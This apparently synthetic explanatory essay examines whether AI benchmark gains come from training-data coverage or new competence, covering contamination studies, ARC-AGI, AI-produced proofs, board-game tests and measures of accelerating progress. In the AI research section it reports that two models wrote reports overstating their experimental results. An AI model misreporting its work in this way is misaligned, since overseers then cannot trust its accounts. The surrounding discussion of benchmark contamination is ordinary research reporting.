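The difference may be because the leading companies kept their training data cleaner, or because their models were good enough to solve the new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't fall, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even heavily affected models had learned something general. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

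Memorised questions explain only part of the falls in score. Models that gave the GSM8K test text a higher probability tended to fall further, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. One of the worst-affected models gave the text a fairly low probability. It had been trained with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and it may have learned the right lines of reasoning from those scores without seeing the questions. Developers can also fit a model to a test by collecting similar problems for training, or by keeping whichever version scores best.

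In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) deliberately made close copies of GSM8K questions. They turned 100 questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. They also made some versions with two extra conditions and others with an irrelevant remark. They tested 25 models, four of which show the range of results.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
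|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (a small Google model) | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 92% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the falls as evidence that language models imitate the reasoning in their training data and cannot reason logically. But GPT-4o lost almost nothing when the names and numbers changed, so that test gives their conclusion little support for the best models. In 2025, Ivanova and colleagues also objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original scores as exact. Each score came from 100 questions, and a model that gets 87% right in the long run will often score 84% or 90% on a particular hundred. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that the falls are not statistically significant on their critics' assumptions. It is still suggestive that 21 of the 25 models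 did unusually well on the original questions, though all 21 results depend on the same hundred questions.

The irrelevant remarks lowered scores more. In one problem Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice 44, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. School problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so some pupils would probably do the same. A model would make this mistake if it had only matched the pattern of earlier problems, or if it had misjudged what it was being asked.

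GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not tested, but the drops in score shrank between later generations. Adding the remark lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 19. Adding the two extra conditions lowered their scores by 7 and 2 points, respectively.

### Giving every model the same practice

The best evidence that practice distorts comparisons comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They studied 56 base models with published training details and up to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. Then they estimated how much better the newer models did for the same compute:

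accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is pretraining compute, c is the level below which models can only guess, r is the score from guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises with compute. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate the newer models are, on average, at equal compute.

They then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Each model went through the material three times, which took a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining. They then measured the lead again.

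| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before | Difference after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC (school science), as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the remaining differences is statistically significant. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already received most of this training. The researchers also created a similar lead among the older models by training only some of them on the same material. Those models moved ahead of the rest by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K.

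Changing a test's format helps to separate practice from memorisation. MMLU normally lists four answers and asks for a letter. In the cloze format, the tester instead measures the probability the model assigns to each full answer as a continuation of the question. The newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared in the cloze format. On ARC and HellaSwag, which testers normally run in that format, the newer models led only after the questions were converted to multiple choice. Memorised questions or greater factual knowledge should have given them a lead in both formats, so their advantage was mostly in answering multiple-choice questions.

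The researchers also compared the best accuracy at each level of compute for models from before and after November 2023. When the models had equal practice, the apparent progress shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. They found similar effects on five harder benchmarks and in 36 chat models, so unequal practice is a serious problem for anyone who uses raw scores to measure the pace of improvement.

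GPT-4 should stay ahead of GPT-3.5 when both have had the same practice, because Epoch AI estimates that it used about eight times as much compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models at equal compute, so their comparison does not rule out a gain from using more. They found that after equal practice, scores rose with compute more regularly than before. Their formula relating scores to compute then accounted for 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K.

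The older models caught up after equal practice, but this also doesn't show that the newer models' extra points were worthless. The older models caught up by learning to solve mathematics problems that were not in their practice material. The researchers compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train that way, and altitude training turned out to be a good way to prepare.

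### Leaks and checks in 2025 and 2026

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much leaked benchmark questions can raise a model's scores. It trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three sets of examples and tested it on six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training examples | Average score | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% | 29.2% |
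| 10,000 clean examples, plus all six tests three times over | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% | 62.5% |

Training on the leaked questions raised the model's score by about 11 points, which is more than the gap between most leading models. Large-scale training without the leaked questions raised it by 19. Even after three passes through the AIME questions, the model got most of them wrong. The study also found that leaks become harder to detect after further reinforcement learning. Today's reasoning models all receive such training, so when a detection tool finds no leak in one of them, that is only weak evidence that the model hadn't seen the questions.

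*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, deliberately trained one model on test data to see how high its scores would go. With test data making up as much as 75% of the last stage of training, the model could match the best comparable models but not greatly exceed them. The benefit tailed off as the share of test data rose, and the model's stories became less coherent and original.

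Measuring pace also depends on whether familiar questions help every model equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on original, reworded and newly written questions from ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU. Contamination raised scores for all models but seldom changed their ranking. This gives some support to older comparisons, but the underlying results date from 2024 or earlier.

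The evidence on newer models is less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, reports that some base models can reproduce complete test questions along with reference answers that were not in the prompt. Across 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. A model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised, so the corrected scores are closer to a lower limit than to a fair estimate. But because leakage differs this much between models, subtracting one model's score from another's does not cancel out its effect.

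Some developers now check for more than identical text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This check addresses leaked items and close copies, but it doesn't remove the effect of practice on the same type of task, which is usually the reason for building such a training set.

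### From part of the gain to all of it

The evidence for step 3 is far stronger on some tests, such as the chess openings and the turned map, than on others, such as programming and drawing. Step 4 would require GPT-4's lead to disappear on altered tasks generally, but it remained on most of Wu and colleagues' tasks. A defender can reply that GPT-4's training data probably also contained more base-9 arithmetic and more upside-down drawings, which nobody can rule out without the data. But this reply broadens "similar examples" from questions like those on the test to anything from which a model could have worked out the method. By that definition, a student who learns addition in base 10 and applies it in base 9 after a few examples would count as having only increased their coverage.

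A fairer version of the sceptic's claim is that GPT-4 improved most on GPT-3.5 in the areas where it had trained most, and that most benchmark questions come from those areas. If so, raw scores overstate its general improvement, by an amount that varies from test to test. OpenAI could measure that amount by giving GPT-3.5's base model the same mathematics practice as GPT-4 and testing both again on new problems, but it has not published such a comparison.

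## Performance on problems unlike the training data

Researchers can also look for new competence by giving models previously unsolved problems or ones a tester has kept secret. This makes it much harder for a model to copy an answer, but it doesn't settle what counts as similar to the training data, because every solution reuses something. For example, a mathematician who proves a new theorem still relies on algebra learned at school.

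Novelty is a matter of degree. A word problem with new numbers is barely new, a known method applied to a question nobody has asked is newer, and a method that joins ideas from two unconnected fields is newer still. To show new competence, a model has to solve a problem far from its training examples, without a lucky guess and without a person supplying the key step. No single test can establish all of this. Developers can train models on puzzles that resemble the secret ones, and the previously unsolved problems that models have solved come mostly from mathematics.

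### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a stricter standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished skill, or how well a system does a task, from how efficiently the system acquires that skill. A developer can make a system skilled at almost any single task by giving it enough practice data or hand-written rules. For example, a chess program that beats the world champion may still be unable to play draughts.

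In simplified form, Chollet's measure is an average over many tasks:

efficiency = average of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

The difficulty of generalising is the share of a new task's solution that cannot be derived from the best solution to the training examples. It is zero if the training solution already works on the task, and close to one if it hardly helps. Suppose two people each win half their games at a new card game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently.

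Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula is mainly useful for designing tests. A good test uses tasks that differ from any practice material and accounts for how much practice the system needed.

### ARC-AGI, from 5% to 99%

Chollet designed such a test, called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second, such as recolouring the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are not public. The puzzles in ARC-AGI require only basic ideas, such as counting, symmetry and what makes an object.

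Epoch AI lists the scores for o3-pro and GPT-5 mini below, along with the best scores to date.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | |
| o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 76% or 88% | |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 59% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90% | 54% |
| Best score | November 2026 | 99% | 96% |

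The four years of larger pretraining runs between GPT-3 and GPT-4o had barely helped with this kind of problem.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, announced o3's result on 20 December 2024 as a breakthrough. The preview version solved 75.7% of the puzzles with six attempts at each, at about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at about $4,500 per puzzle. In both runs it submitted its most common answer. Making about 170 times as many attempts roughly halved the errors. Since six attempts were enough for 75.7%, voting among many answers explains little of the rise from GPT-4o's 5%.

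The reasoning written out within each attempt, about 50 pages of it, mattered much more. Even in March 2026, the newest base models still did poorly on these puzzles when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. But the amount of computation needed fell. A year after the preview, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher than o3's expensive run for about $12 a puzzle, less than a three-hundredth of the cost.

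Practice probably also raised the preview's score. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored 53% at medium effort, and OpenAI said it had not trained that version on ARC puzzles. The two versions also differed in size and computing budget, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of practice. Still, 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score. Reasoning training had given o3 an ability that GPT-4o lacked.

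ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but used harder rules, often several at once, and models scored much lower on it. People also find the new puzzles harder, but a model that had learned a fully general way of finding rules should have kept more of its score than o3-pro did.

The later rise to 96% is difficult to interpret. ARC-AGI-2 came with public practice puzzles, and a developer can write a program that generates thousands more. In late 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's own mapping of digits to colours in its written reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned colours. The model's training data evidently included many ARC puzzles. Such training doesn't reveal the rule of a secret puzzle, but it does make a test designed to resist practice more familiar. Nobody has published a comparison that gives older and newer models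 the same practice before the test, which would separate the effect of practice from other improvements in the models.

### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes.

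ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the spring's leading models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and identified three common failures. In one, a model correctly saw the local effect of an action but misunderstood how the whole game worked.

By September the test was close to saturated. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, quotes scores from OpenAI's launch table of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much Astra's result depends on the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard set-up, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, OpenAI's system also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

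| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's memory system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More computation can't explain the difference between the columns, because the higher scores took less of it. On games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the memory system. In the standard set-up, it apparently wasted many of its tokens rederiving earlier conclusions. It still scored 62.7% in that set-up, far above GPT-5.5's 0.43%.

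Outside programmers had already shown how much the software around a model can affect its score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho has a model write a program that imitates the game, then tests the program against what happens in the game. Because anyone can study the public games, this result is weaker evidence than Astra's result on games that are not public.

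Astra also learned the games in few moves. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the human baseline. With the memory system and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in number of actions even after models could finish the games. People are still far more cost-efficient. The human testers earned about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would have paid for almost 1,500 human attempts.

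Counting actions measures only the experience a player gains inside the game. Chollet's formula also divides by prior knowledge, and Astra started with far more knowledge than any person has. Outsiders don't know how many small puzzle games OpenAI used in training. If it used thousands, Astra's quick play could be partly due to that training. ARC Prize calls the result a step change in ability, but not proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike most real work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

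### Proofs nobody had written

Models' mathematical results in autumn 2026 are the strongest evidence that not all gains come from coverage in the training data, because a model can't memorise the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In March 2023, GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the AMC 10, a competition for school students.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that they fall into 372 groups of results and include solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the model used an average of about three hours of computation per solution.

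One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3 in clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99% of a large set of these equations. The conjecture states that, on a big enough clock, finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless there are also efficient methods for a huge class of difficult problems. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, the approximation methods already in use are about as good as any efficient method can be.

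Mathematicians usually prove such statements by translating a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Here the translation must encode each possible answer as a long string of symbols, and each equation compares two positions in the strings. The proof depends on finding a code for which properly encoded answers satisfy nearly all the equations and all other strings satisfy very few.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She spent weeks studying the AI's proof with Khot and other specialists. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) that earlier attempts used two standard codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and that she has traced exactly where each got stuck. The AI's proof uses a new tree-based code that avoids the limitations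 of both.

Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, quotes Moshkovitz's first reaction, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She later called it "Hadamard with a noise test", and both of those components are standard. Noise tests check whether a small random change to a position changes the symbol there. The new part is a construction that makes the Hadamard Code and a noise test work together, which specialists had failed to do. Moshkovitz also picked out smaller ideas that could be useful elsewhere, including a trick with harmonic numbers for bounding a probability.

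This result is very different from a gain that comes from training data covering more of the test material. The data contained the failed attempts and the general strategy, but not the step that specialists had been missing.

Human experts understood a second proof sooner. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a fairly simple formula turns many yes-or-no inputs into a number that varies, at least one input must have a substantial influence on the result. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved this with an internal Claude model and its own research software, and the proof has passed a check in Lean. Aaronson does not know how much the software contributed. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof themselves, given some more years.

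Checking a proof in Lean establishes that the theorem is true, but not that the method is new. Specialists have to read the argument to judge that, and OpenAI's papers are hard to read. A team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's paper on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the computer-checked proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different ones. Specialists who read only the paper may therefore misjudge whether the computer-checked proof is original.

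Some of the results contradict what most experts believed. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any method can solve a certain logic problem. In May another internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls that the first historically significant proof by an AI model and notes that it brought in ideas from a distant field. A model that only repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have tried to prove both the hypothesis and the conjecture.

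The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that the May result lacked a control. A mathematician got GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce it. OpenAI had also probably searched through many of Erdős's problems before finding one its model could solve. These are good reasons not to treat the announcement as proof of a sudden jump from one model to the next. They don't show that the ability was old, because no one had solved the problem before and GPT-4 could not have come close. A lucky search also could not produce a long, correct proof. The search does affect the success rate, which was about one problem in ten in October.

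That rate, or at least the difficulty of the problems models can solve, kept rising. In October Aaronson predicted that doubters would point out that the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was still unsolved. Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

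### Why mathematics may be a special case

In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam accepts that models are becoming superhuman at formal mathematics, but thinks this is weak evidence about their ability in other fields. A computer can check a proof almost perfectly, at no risk and without waiting for results from the physical world, so a developer can generate unlimited practice problems and reward the model for each answer that passes. Chess and Go have the same features, and the programs that mastered them did not become good at anything else. Naam adds that models still need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from experience.

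His argument explains how models could have become so good at proofs, and it is a sound reason not to expect the same progress in, say, management or medicine. But it doesn't show that the models produced the proofs only because their training covered similar problems. Millions of other practice problems cannot contain the missing step in the Unique Games Conjecture, and neither does a mathematician's education. In Chollet's terms, the models have shown great skill at tasks with high generalisation difficulty. Their efficiency is still unknown, because nobody outside the companies knows how much practice the models needed.

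The argument also implies that models should do much worse on unfamiliar tasks outside the fields where developers can generate unlimited practice. Two kinds of test provide evidence on this.

### Learning an obscure board game

EBR-bench tests whether a model improves at *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated and fairly obscure card-based board game, by playing it repeatedly. The model gets the rulebook, a card database and a place to keep notes. It plays the opening part of the game 10 or more times, and only the last few playthroughs count toward its score. The maximum score is 21 objectives.

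In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. An experienced human player had reached 20. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher level.

The game's main hazard, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty, so keeping fatigue low makes the day last longer.

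| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | About 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | About 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | About 5.3 |

The models also explored very little. There are 32 basic deck types, and the best deck can score perhaps twice as much as the worst, but every model used one type for at least half of its practice games. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI thought that focused training could probably improve play, but that companies hadn't made the effort for this game. It concluded that models were still fairly limited by their training data.

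That finding is already partly out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that the best models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. The human scores come from 13 people, most of whom had at most ten playthroughs to learn the game.

GPT-6 Astra first achieved this by exploiting a single card that lets a player bypass much of the game, including fatigue. It got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing one researcher's reports. Epoch AI has since banned the card so that the benchmark tests more than one discovery. Still, finding the trick in an obscure game counts in Astra's favour, since the best human player had found it too and earlier models had not used the card to its full potential.

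A high score still doesn't show that a model learned during the test. To measure that, Epoch AI compares a model's best result at the end of 10 playthroughs with its best result when it gets only two:

learning score = best of the last two in a run of 10 − best of two in a run of two

In July, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one set-up, and other leading models gained two or three. Models have therefore begun to learn from experience on this game, but the gains are modest for eight additional playthroughs, each of which takes a person two to four hours.

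The test's set-up makes these gains hard to interpret precisely. Models have to summarise their history when it grows too long, and changing when they do so moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or almost three objectives. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, praised the game as a benchmark but thought the note-taking arrangements held models back. Epoch AI agrees that the test probably understates how much models can learn.

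Models have improved faster at better-known games. Epoch AI reports that leading models could barely beat the popular card game *Slay the Spire* a few months before October, when they were winning over 90% of games at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest.

### Inventing a training method

AI research offers a test closer to valuable work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would match one people had recently developed. Neither model had seen the human method. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models wrote reports that overstated their results.

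These low figures show that a measurable goal isn't enough for success. Training methods can be scored, just as proofs can be checked. But testing each new method takes an experiment on expensive hardware with noisy results, while a proof checker gives a definite answer at almost no cost. A model can also practise on far more proofs than training experiments.

Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task but did not fully solve it. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their improvement isn't evidence of new competence.

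The AI company Prime Intellect set agents a related task, speeding up a training run, and gave them no internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results. None found a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled published ones.

The models did worse still when they had to decide for themselves what to try. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars for each. The papers' original researchers reviewed the agents' submissions and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their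 most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, and two cases are too few to give a failure rate. However, the evidence that the agents gave up early and underspent comes from their logs, so it doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment.

More recent evidence from inside OpenAI is mixed. Researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea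 was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

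## Whether progress has sped up

If Codex now gives OpenAI's researchers ideas as well as code, each model may help them build the next one sooner. Progress would then accelerate, meaning that some measure of ability would rise at an increasing rate. Anyone who claims this has to name the measure, because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another.

A company's time horizon is the length of task that its best model completes half the time. If that horizon quadruples every year, METR's formula, with its usual slope of 0.6, predicts how often each year's model would complete a 16-hour task.

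| Year | Time horizon | Doublings since the start | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 8% |
| 1 | 4 hours | 2 | 23% |
| 2 | 16 hours | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 64 hours | 6 | 77% |
| 4 | 256 hours | 8 | 92% |

Progress measured in hours accelerates sharply, from 3 hours gained in the first year to 192 in the fourth. The number of doublings per year stays constant, while the success rate rises faster at first and then more slowly. Researchers looking for acceleration mostly use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or the logarithm of the time horizon. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so an upward bend means that the doubling time has shortened.

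### The break of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in the growth rate of the ECI, its combined score from many benchmarks, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the point where the lines meet, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

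An acceleration is likely, but its size is very uncertain because the estimate rests on seventeen data points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than a single line in 80–90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the more complicated fit.

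The date of the break is also odd, because Epoch AI connects it with the rise of reasoning models, yet even the latest date in its interval comes before OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. The method may be responsible, since it fits two lines that have to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, the lines can't reproduce the jump, and they fit it best when the steep line starts early. GPT-4's long lead also pushes the break earlier. In this data the best score rose by only 0.8 points in the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so almost any later period looks fast by comparison.

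To cover the early years, Epoch AI relaxed its usual rules and included models from before 2023, most of which have few scores. It put the original GPT-3.5 at 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122, which spans more than two years of progress at 8.3 points a year. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the early models doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

It found a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons, whose logarithm has risen 40% faster since October 2024. It is some reassurance that both measures sped up in the same year, but they aren't independent, because both draw heavily on programming tasks. If companies shifted their training towards such tasks in 2024, both measures would rise faster even if ability elsewhere improved no faster than before.

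Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for a model, so a small gain in ability there adds many minutes to the time horizon. GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of 6.6 minutes in April 2024 and o1 had one of 39 minutes that December, so the leading models crossed most of that range around the time of the break. This effect could explain a burst in 2024, but not the pace afterwards. The horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 to almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 eleven months later, doubling about every four months.

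### Four measures and eight curves

A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past data, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) judged each curve by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with later results, then repeated the process after adding each new data point. Its main measure was the typical prediction error over the next six months.

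They compared eight curves, where y is the score, t is time and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Never changes |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump once and then settle at a new rate |
| Bent line | One line, or two that meet | Changes at most once |
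| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a definite date |

The researchers applied all eight to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Progress since 2023 had clearly sped up on the first three, and separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

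The split benefits from hindsight, since it relies on a distinction that became important only in autumn 2024. A forecaster that June would not have had this advantage. "Reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning, let models do more computation per answer and taught them to write out their working at length. The study can't separate their effects.

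More frequent releases don't explain the result. Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions when it repeated the analysis with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and again when it used daily values that rise smoothly from one record to the next.

The study cannot show how progress will continue, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split. If the split is right, models will keep improving at their present, faster rate, whereas a hyperbola fitted to similar data rises to infinity within a finite time.

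A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML, with no sign of acceleration. WeirdML is a programming test, so its subject alone can't explain the steady pace. But its rules are unusual. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed an acceleration.

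The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics. Answers in both fields are easy to check automatically, and the companies have said they want to improve there. Some of the acceleration is therefore probably due to targeted work in these two fields. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### Reports of a slowdown

In late 2024, while these trends were accelerating, press reports about disappointing training runs led many readers to conclude that progress was stalling.

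About pretraining the reports were right, at least at OpenAI, whose main models hardly improved at predicting text until the end of 2025. As a forecast of ability they failed within months. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, listed the changes over most of 2025 to explain why the International AI Safety Report needed an early update:

| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | Later in 2025 |
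|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5% | 25% |
| FrontierMath | 10% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75% | 85% |
| Time horizon | 40 minutes | Over 2 hours |

They say these gains came largely without bigger training runs. The reports had focused on pretraining just as another source of progress was taking over. The reports were right that pretraining progress had slowed, but it sped up again in 2026.

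Reinforcement learning may also reach a limit. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 figures, put growth at about ten times a year, compared with about three times before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of spending on compute. A company can multiply a budget many times over in a year only while that budget is a small part of the total. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still about ten times a year. Their tasks differ from the January set, so the two rates are only roughly comparable, but they show no acceleration during 2026 either.

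### METR inside Anthropic

The argument for a second, more recent acceleration comes mostly from one company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees.

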